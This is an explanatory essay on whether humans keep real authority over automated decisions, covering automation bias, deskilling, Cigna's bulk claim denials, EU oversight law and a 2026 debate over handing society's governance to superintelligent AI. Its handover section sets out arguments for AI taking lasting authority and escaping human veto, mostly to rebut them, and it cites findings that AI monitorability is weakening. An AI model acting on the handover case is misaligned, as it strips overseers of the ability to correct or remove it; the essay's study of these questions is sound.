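This exception covers only what she wants, not how to get it. If she wants a quiet beach and picks a noisy one, a program with better information could have chosen better for her. Asking her also takes time, so a program that predicts her coffee order correctly 99 per cent of the time may save her more trouble by ordering without asking than it causes by getting one order in 100 wrong. When a town decides where to build a road, its residents want different things, so no single person's preference makes an answer right. A program might predict what every resident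 wants, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each preference.

The deferral rule could give people more decisions if being asked were valuable in itself. That value would offset some of the burden of asking, or even outweigh it, so a person might keep a decision that a machine would make more accurately. Determining how large the value is requires an argument about why people should have authority at all, because records of who was right don't measure it.

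## Why a person with the final say may not be in control

A rule can assign a decision to a person without giving her much influence over it. To correct a machine's mistake, she has to look at the case, notice that the machine is wrong, work out a better answer, and have the time and backing to insist on it.

Suppose a program that assesses benefit claims makes 100 mistakes a month. An official has to approve every decision and has the formal authority to change any of them. She looks properly at 80 of the 100 mistaken cases, notices a problem in 64, works out the right answer in 51 and manages to change 41. At each step she succeeds in about 80 per cent of the remaining cases, but 59 wrong decisions still go out under her name.

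### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined factories and aircraft in which automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator had to step in when something went wrong. Operators therefore spent much of their time watching for rare faults. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor for faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

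Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the operator's role. Engineers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer considers more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the engineers thought human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called checking the computer "an impossible task", which is too strong for decisions that are easier to check than to make. For example, a driver can see that a suggested route uses a closed bridge without being able to plan a better one. But the argument works well where checking a decision means doing the job again.

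Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a boiler slowly loses heat, the controls can burn more fuel to keep the temperature steady, and the operator sees normal readings until the controls reach their limit. She then has to take over a failing system without knowing how it got there. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

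Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. She added that if a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Today's most advanced AI is instead becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that help people catch a model's undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

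### Accepting a wrong answer

Even an attentive person may accept a machine's answer when her own evidence should have led her to reject it, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of *commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of *omission*, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she diagnoses a fracture because the program wrongly detected one, and an error of omission if she overlooks a real fracture because the program missed it.

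One way to measure errors of commission, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes, is to count the cases in which a person abandons a right first answer for a machine's wrong one. By this measure, the endoscopists described earlier showed much more automation bias than the radiologists reading knee scans, yet only the endoscopists achieved synergy. Automation bias therefore doesn't prove that people would do better without AI, but it does show that an AI can change a decision the person would have got right.

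The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. This adds to the problem described earlier, in which people search less because they expect the machine to succeed. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that its effect on automation bias seems to vary with the task.

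A machine can also influence decisions without making people less accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people working without recommendations demanded fairly strong evidence before answering yes. Recommendations lowered that standard as much for experts as for novices, even though experts were better at telling cases apart.

Suppose a loan officer assesses 50 applicants who would repay and 50 who would not. On her own, she rejects 15 who would repay and approves 5 who would not. With the program's recommendations, she rejects 5 who would repay and approves 15 who would not. She makes 20 mistakes either way, so a test of accuracy would show no effect, but the program has made the bank's lending much less cautious, possibly without anyone at the bank deciding to do that.

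People do not always defer more to a machine over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back. Those judges kept real authority, but whether this helped defendants depends on whether the judges or the tool assessed risk more accurately.

### Losing the skill to disagree

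A person needs skill to overrule a machine well, and using the machine may weaken that skill. Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator reaches a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An experienced operator can lose this skill without practice. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

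In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among 19 doctors experienced in colonoscopy, at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to help detect growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without the tool. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The fall was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

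The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. For example, the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could not adjust for differences nobody recorded.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

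| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Three of the experienced doctors did worse after using AI than before, and three did better.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The tool also did not noticeably improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

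The Norwegian trial has its own weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also counted growths using the doctors' own size estimates and did not confirm in a laboratory which were adenomas. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a modest loss of skill, though probably not with one as large as in Poland.

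Two other studies suggest that there is no general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of data in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced it, though doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later did better when they worked independently, but it used past records from only six endoscopists.

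The Polish study's question is more relevant to a doctor who oversees AI, because she has to notice the AI's mistakes while using it every day. The Norwegian trial is better evidence of what happens if she stops using it. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If AI did cause the fall in Poland, occasional work without it may not be enough practice, because those doctors were still performing some colonoscopies unaided.

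### Reviewing claims in bulk

Even an attentive and skilled reviewer has no real authority if she has no time to look at the cases. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

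PXDX was simple software that compared claims with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for each illness. If a claim did not match, the program marked it for denial, and a doctor signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

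One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One case cannot show how often the list was wrong, and Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said it picked out claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If he was right, the denials may mostly have been sound, but the doctors' signatures still added nothing to them.

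The people who wrote the list had most of the real authority over these claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Its officials estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test. That decision affected far more claims than a doctor could have by reading a few files carefully.

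A California lawsuit later alleged that Cigna had wrongly delegated to the PXDX system its duty to evaluate claims, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

Less extreme workloads can have a similar effect if rejecting a recommendation takes much longer than accepting it. Suppose an official has 1,000 recommendations to process in eight hours. Accepting one takes ten seconds, while rejecting one takes five minutes because she has to write a justification. Even if she knew immediately which were wrong, she would have time to reject only 64. If the program had made 100 mistakes, at least 36 would go through.

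### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, the rules for a decision depend partly on whether a human is involved. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly serious way. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

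The word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid, since an organisation might add an employee who approves everything. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would probably not meet that standard.

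In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

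The court was concerned that applicants would otherwise have no effective protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court therefore considered what determines the outcome rather than who has formal authority. But it did not settle how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. A person who usually agrees with a score has not necessarily given up control. If the score is right 98 per cent of the time, even a perfect reviewer would reject it in only 2 per cent of cases.

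The EU's AI Act goes further by setting requirements for the overseer's situation. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes software for sorting job applications and scoring credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to enable overseers to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

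- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

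These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

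Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no standard for how many mistakes an overseer should catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn a bank's staff about automation bias, for example, but the bank decides whether they review 40 applications a day or 400. Another article does require organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

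Rules requiring human oversight will also be difficult to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. It is much easier for an inspector to check that a system has a stop button than to check whether a tired employee will press it at the right moment.

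### Green's case against oversight rules

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if they lead people to think a bad system is safe. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that covered public agencies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others emphasised that officials should keep discretion, or required "meaningful" human review. Green argued that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore allow agencies to adopt faulty algorithms on the assurance that someone will catch the mistakes.

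When mistakes get through, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official who approved them, even though that official may have had no part in choosing the algorithm and too little time to check it. For example, a company doctor who had not written the list signed van Terheyden's denial letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the principle of *tracing*, that responsibility for a system's behaviour should lead back to someone who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who lacks time or information does not fit that description.

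Green proposed that a government agency should justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If an algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it even with a person checking its decisions. Green did not want governments to ban algorithms completely or to let them decide alone.

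Defenders of human oversight can reply that an unreliable reviewer may still be worth having. Because the official corrected 41 of 100 mistakes, 41 people got the right decision. This is a good reply if she overturned few correct decisions. It is weaker if the agency would have rejected the program without the promise that she would check it, because that promise would then have allowed the other 59 mistakes.

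They can also point out that people's performance depends on how an organisation uses them. When endoscopists in one of the medical studies overrode the AI, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong. Fact-checkers caught more mistakes when they saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict. These results suggest that some oversight can work, but they do not support a general rule that assumes any human reviewer is good enough. They are compatible with Green's proposal, since he asks agencies to produce this kind of evidence.

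Another reply is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain circumstances that no form covered, and an official can listen and make an exception. Green accepts that individual circumstances often call for human judgement. But an official can use that judgement only if she hears the explanation and has the discretion to act on it.

Under Green's alternative, the people who approve an algorithm may know little about it and accept the agency's report as readily as a busy official accepts a recommendation. They also approve it before it is used, so they cannot catch its mistakes about particular families. Public approval could prevent agencies from adopting bad systems, but people would still need a way to challenge individual decisions.

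### Testing for real authority

An organisation can test whether its reviewers have real authority by checking five conditions.

| Condition | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Independent information | Check whether the reviewer sees the original evidence and can form a view without the machine's answer |
| Time | Measure how long a careful review takes, and compare this with the time available |
| Competence | Regularly give the reviewer cases to decide without the machine |
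| Power to refuse | Compare the work, delay and personal consequences of rejecting an answer with those of accepting it |
| A record of right overrides | Check a random sample of decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the machine |

The simplest way to get independent information is to ask reviewers to record an answer before they see the machine's. This may not produce the best decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who consulted the AI from the start did better than those who answered first. But without some of these initial answers, nobody can tell how often the machine changes the reviewer's mind. A hospital could collect them for a small sample of patients and let doctors use the AI from the start for the rest.

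An organisation that meets the time condition may have to admit that a machine makes most of its decisions. Suppose a bank uses a program to assess 400 loan applications a day, and an officer needs 12 minutes to review each one carefully. One officer can review 40 in eight hours. The bank can hire nine more officers, or it can choose 40 applications for review and accept that the program decides the other 360. It should not have one officer sign all 400 and then call them human decisions.

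A reviewer's power to refuse a machine's answer depends on the workplace as well as the software. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to slow down. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control during the night shift unless managers were present. Those operators could refuse the machine, although management did not want them to. A reviewer who can reject an answer only by risking her job has much less power than the rules suggest.

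The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of whether a person is in control. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and two officials each override it 50 times. One picks cases almost at random, so only two or three of her overrides are right. The other is right 30 times and wrong 20 times. Both affect outcomes at the same override rate, but only the second official's decisions depend much on the facts. If a third official never overrides the program, all 50 mistakes stand, and no one can tell from the usual statistics whether she examined the cases and missed the mistakes or never looked.

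Organisations can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting a few wrong answers, as long as someone corrects any they miss before they affect anyone. The number should be small because, as Bainbridge warned, operators will stop trusting a computer if managers artificially make it fail more often. As the machine gets better, reviewers will find fewer genuine mistakes to correct, which partly explains the dominance trap. An organisation then needs more cases to tell whether their overrides help.

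It can also be hard to tell which overrides were right. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. It could have a second officer judge a sample of applications without seeing the first officer's decision or the program's, or lend to a few applicants it would normally reject. Complaints are a poor substitute for such checks because many people do not complain. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so even if none of those appeals had succeeded, the company would have known little about whether the other denials were right.

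These conditions apply to officials and professionals. A patient who refuses an operation also needs information, enough time and the power to say no, but not a record of being right.

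## Should people keep authority when machines decide better?

If machines come to decide most things better than people do, whether people should keep authority depends on what justifies it. An official who reviews a machine's decisions needs a record of good decisions to justify the role, while a patient can refuse an operation without one. People should give up authority as machines overtake them if a whole society is like the official, but can keep it and accept worse results if society is like the patient. AI executives argued about this in public in November 2026.

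### The dispute of November 2026

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human intelligence. People familiar with the company's internal discussions said some employees agreed that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

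Executives at rival companies had already spoken against a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

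Amodei answered the Axios report the same day and called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him calling AI governance "a terrible idea". Altman had used the same words about handover at a conference that month, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The three executives therefore all publicly oppose handing control to AI. Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products.

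His reply did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. That fits his distinction if he meant tasks like driving. In a 2024 essay he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is closer to governing, though he offered it as only one possibility and noted that the systems' judgment could derive from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse.

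Commentators disagree about how to interpret this record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The remarks Mills quotes show that Amodei wants AI to make some life-and-death decisions, but not that he wants it to have lasting authority over society.

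The line between governing and completing a task is also less clear than Amodei's examples suggest. A program that decides which of a country's hospitals to close is both completing a task someone gave it and governing. A more useful test is whether people set the goal and can take the decision back. Even then, a government that delegates decisions about hospitals this year, benefits next year and sentencing the year after may end up close to handover without ever choosing it.

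Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that handover will happen. He said in a lecture that people share this view because they think handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). But he told Axios that some people do think it is good. Ball rejects the consensus view and argues that people who hold it would have predicted far more unemployment by now than there is.

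### The case for handover

Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in some country, and driverless cars would kill 1,000. Keeping human drivers would then mean 9,000 more deaths a year. Mills reports that supporters of giving AI more authority reason this way. They think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational, or even unethical, to refuse it control.

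The same argument applies to governments. A health minister who funds the wrong programme can cause more deaths than any driver. If an AI would have spent the money better, people die under the minister's plan because others wanted a human in charge, and nobody asked those who die whether they would accept that. People already defer to experts when lives are at stake, as airline passengers do when they leave the landing to the pilot.

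Supporters of handing decisions to AI can also argue that it might be more responsive to what people want than elected politicians are. A voter chooses between a few parties every four or five years. An AI could talk to every citizen for hours, keep a record of everything they said, and look for policies that most of them would like.

The writer Scott Alexander goes further in an essay quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026). If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it had the values they intended, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". The reasoning is that if the AI really is wiser than people and just as well-meaning, every human veto replaces a better decision with a worse one.

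Another argument for handover is an analogy with the aristocracy, which lost power during the industrial revolution. Few people now regret that, because many aristocrats stayed comfortable and everyone else's interests began to count for more. If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, a permanent human monopoly on power might look as unfair as aristocratic rule. However, aristocrats in democracies still have an equal vote, while handover would deny people even an equal share of power.

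Mowshowitz does not welcome handing authority to AI, but he thinks the alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. A company or country that waits for people to decide may lose to one that doesn't. The only other plan he considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI. He is arguing that people will be unable to keep authority, which doesn't show that they ought to give it up. His argument also makes limits on AI's capabilities more attractive.

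The case for handover is weak where it moves from letting machines make particular decisions to giving them lasting authority. A country can allow driverless cars, save the 9,000 lives, and still keep the power to take the cars off the road. Supporters of handover have to show that keeping this power does more harm than good, and they have to answer six reasons for human authority, not all of which depend on people making better decisions.

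### Legitimacy and rule by experts

The idea that those who know best should rule is at least as old as Plato, and philosophers call it *epistocracy*. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist, for example, may know what her neighbour should eat without having the right to decide it for him.

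Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, and can suspect that any group picked for its knowledge has biases nobody has noticed. They could all accept equal votes, provided that elections lead to better decisions than choosing at random. Estlund therefore compares results only among the ways of deciding that people could reasonably accept.

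Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), objects that people have a right to competent government. A defendant should not go to prison because the jury was ignorant or inattentive, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint when they must obey laws chosen by careless voters. His argument may work better for AI than for human experts. If an AI had forecast the effects of 1,000 laws far more accurately than any ministry, and anyone could check the record, it would be unreasonable to deny that the AI was the better forecaster. But the record would not show which effects are worth having, so people could still reasonably refuse to let the AI choose a government's goals.

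Voters might also choose handover themselves. A large majority after a fair debate would give it a better claim to legitimacy than self-appointed experts have. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates, but they can change a central bank's mandate, whereas handover is lasting. A woman born ten years after the vote would live under a government she had not chosen and could never remove. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. For the same reason, a vote can justify delegating decisions much more easily than giving up the power to take them back.

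Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate process would begin by deciding whether to build AI that can replace human labour, and that nobody has voted on this. He quotes Amodei, who suggested in February that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values. Amodei said he would not do this yet because legislation is so slow. In September, Amodei said he might favour joint oversight by a group of democratic governments, which he expected would take years to arrange.

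Lovely asks for more than democracies usually provide, since people have rarely voted on an invention before anyone built it. Elected governments can regulate AI companies whenever they choose, but this answers Lovely well only if they can still do so after they notice a problem. If AI develops as fast as Amodei expects, the slowness of legislation is also a reason to slow down the companies.

### Algocracy

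John Danaher applied the debate about experts to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses *algocracy* to mean a system in which algorithms do much of the governing. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand the reasons behind them. Algorithms that people cannot follow make both harder, so relying on them threatens legitimacy even if the decisions are good.

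Danaher separated the problem of opacity from the worry that governments and companies collect data in secret, which privacy laws could address. He was pessimistic about the remedies for opacity. Refusing to use the algorithms would mean giving up better decisions, and he doubted that people could keep up by enhancing their minds or using algorithms of their own.

One objection is that people are opaque too. In a 2019 paper, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers. A judge can give reasons for a sentence without knowing what influenced her, and nobody can inspect her brain to find out. A defendant can appeal her decision to another court, but a government could also provide appeals against a machine's decisions. The need for appeals is therefore a reason to build good institutions around machines, and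 not necessarily a reason to avoid them.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram made a more ambitious objection in *Rule by Automation* (2022), arguing that automation can make people freer and more equal because it removes the discretion that lets one person dominate another. A woman whose benefits depend on an official's mood is in a worse position than one whose claim goes to a program that treats everyone alike. This is a good reason to let programs apply rules that a legislature has made, but a much weaker one for handover, in which AI would also make the rules and people would depend on its discretion instead of the official's.

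Danaher's requirement is also too demanding if it means that every citizen must understand every decision. Few people understand their country's tax law. They rely on journalists, judges and opposition parties to understand it and complain when something is wrong, so legitimacy may require only that enough independent people can follow what a government does. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years no human will understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, nobody could scrutinize the government on citizens' behalf, and voters would choose between policies that even their advisers couldn't explain.

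### Accountability and the responsibility gap

When a government decision ruins someone's life, that person usually wants somebody to answer for it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they know how it will behave and can control it. But the developer of a learning machine may not be able to predict its behaviour, and its operator may not be able to change it in time. In that case nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, and blaming the machine seems pointless.

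The law can close part of this gap by deciding in advance who pays. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes even if the employers did nothing wrong, and a government could make an AI's developer or owner pay in the same way. A developer who could not foresee a particular mistake could still foresee that the AI would make some. Such a rule would compensate victims, but it may not satisfy people who want to see a guilty person punished, a problem Danaher calls the "retribution gap".

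Having someone to blame probably does not justify additional deaths. Suppose doctors' errors kill 20 of every 10,000 patients in a hospital, and a program's errors would kill 5. Keeping the doctors for that reason would mean 15 more deaths per 10,000 patients. A human signature also may not provide real accountability. Green argued that, under oversight rules, the official who signs may take the blame for a system she did not choose and had no time to check.

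Pope Leo XIV defended human responsibility in an address to AI researchers and experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personality, and called machines instruments, not persons. He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) adds that developers of AI agents should clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. If the law treated an AI as a person, a company might be able to shift the blame to a machine that has no money to pay damages and isn't deterred by prison.

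The Pope's position covers institutions as well as individual decisions. Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that he called for international oversight and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he considered it most urgent to identify international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice. Weapons are a hard case for his position. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. A country that kept its soldiers accountable but lost the war might also lose the courts that hold them accountable. A ban that all sides obeyed would avoid this problem, which is a good reason to want international institutions.

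### Personal autonomy

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by judging for themselves. An AI that decided better would easily pass this test. But Raz added that the matter must not be one where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious example. A program might pick a better husband for a woman than she would, but if she married him on its orders, she would lose something that the better marriage might not replace.

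Personal autonomy justifies keeping human authority over fewer decisions than it seems to. A driver's choice to keep driving also affects the child on the crossing. A person can also use her autonomy to delegate, as she does when she follows a navigation app. A national budget is not part of anyone's private life. If 50 million people vote, each has almost no effect on the result, so losing the right to vote deprives nobody of much personal control.

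Supporters of human authority can reply that people value taking part even when their effect is small. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei made the related point in his post that people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, so that they keep their understanding of important matters and their control over them. That is a good reason to give people the option, but not to impose worse results on others. Few patients, for example, would agree to surgery by a less capable surgeon because the surgeon valued taking part.

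Altman's remark about curing cancer has the same limitation. Healthy people may refuse to give up all control of the future for a cure, but someone with six months to live may accept that trade immediately. People probably do not have to choose between a cure and control, because a government can approve an AI-designed drug without giving the AI lasting authority over anything.

### No neutral score

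Before anyone can say that an AI decides better, someone has to define what counts as better. For many public decisions, people disagree about this even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose a government has $100 million left to spend, and an AI perfectly predicts the effects of three plans.

| Plan | Lives saved | Years of life gained | Extra income for the poorest 100,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
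| Heart treatment for older people | 200 | 1,600 | $0 |
| Intensive care for newborn babies | 40 | 3,000 | $0 |
| Cash payments | 0 | 0 | $1,000 each |

The first plan is best if every life counts equally, and the second if every year of life does. The third may appeal to someone who thinks the government's main duty is to the poor. A more accurate forecast would not settle which plan is right. The claim that lives will be lost if people refuse AI's decisions assumes everyone has already agreed to judge plans by the number of lives they save.

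An AI that learned what everyone values and looked for a fair compromise, as a supporter of handover might propose, would still have to decide how to combine people's views. If 60 per cent of people slightly prefer heart treatment and 40 per cent care passionately about newborn babies, majority rule would lead to funding heart treatment, while a method that counts strength of feeling may lead to funding newborn care. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, so even a superintelligent AI could not find one. It could collect more information than rankings, such as how strongly people feel, but it would still have to decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

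There may also be correct answers to moral questions, which a wiser AI could discover. But people who disagreed with its answers could not check them independently, and Estlund would still ask what made it boss. Voting lets people with different values settle on a decision without ranking any of them above the others, though it does not reveal which values are right.

Some disagreements that seem to be about values are really about facts. If two ministers argue about prison because one believes it reduces crime and the other does not, a good forecast may end the argument. Better AI could therefore reduce the number of decisions in which disagreement about values is a reason to keep people in charge, though it would probably not eliminate them.

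### The ability to correct mistakes

Karl Popper argued in 1945 that the great advantage of democracy is that people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, which is valuable even if they often choose badly. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose an AI government would probably produce 10 more units of welfare a year than a human one, but might produce 100 fewer. The table shows the expected gain over 50 years, depending on whether people can end its rule.

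| Chance that the AI governs badly | Permanent rule | People can end it after one bad year | As before, but with a 20% chance that they wrongly end good rule after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| 1% | 445 | 494 | 445 |
| 5% | 225 | 470 | 423 |
| 10% | −50 | 440 | 395 |

At a 5 per cent risk, the power to end the AI's rule more than doubles the expected gain. At 10 per cent, permanent rule is worse than having no AI government. The last column accounts for the best objection, that people may use this power badly. Even then, the power is worth keeping unless the chance of bad government is below about 1 per cent. The figures are invented, but the result is similar whenever the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain.

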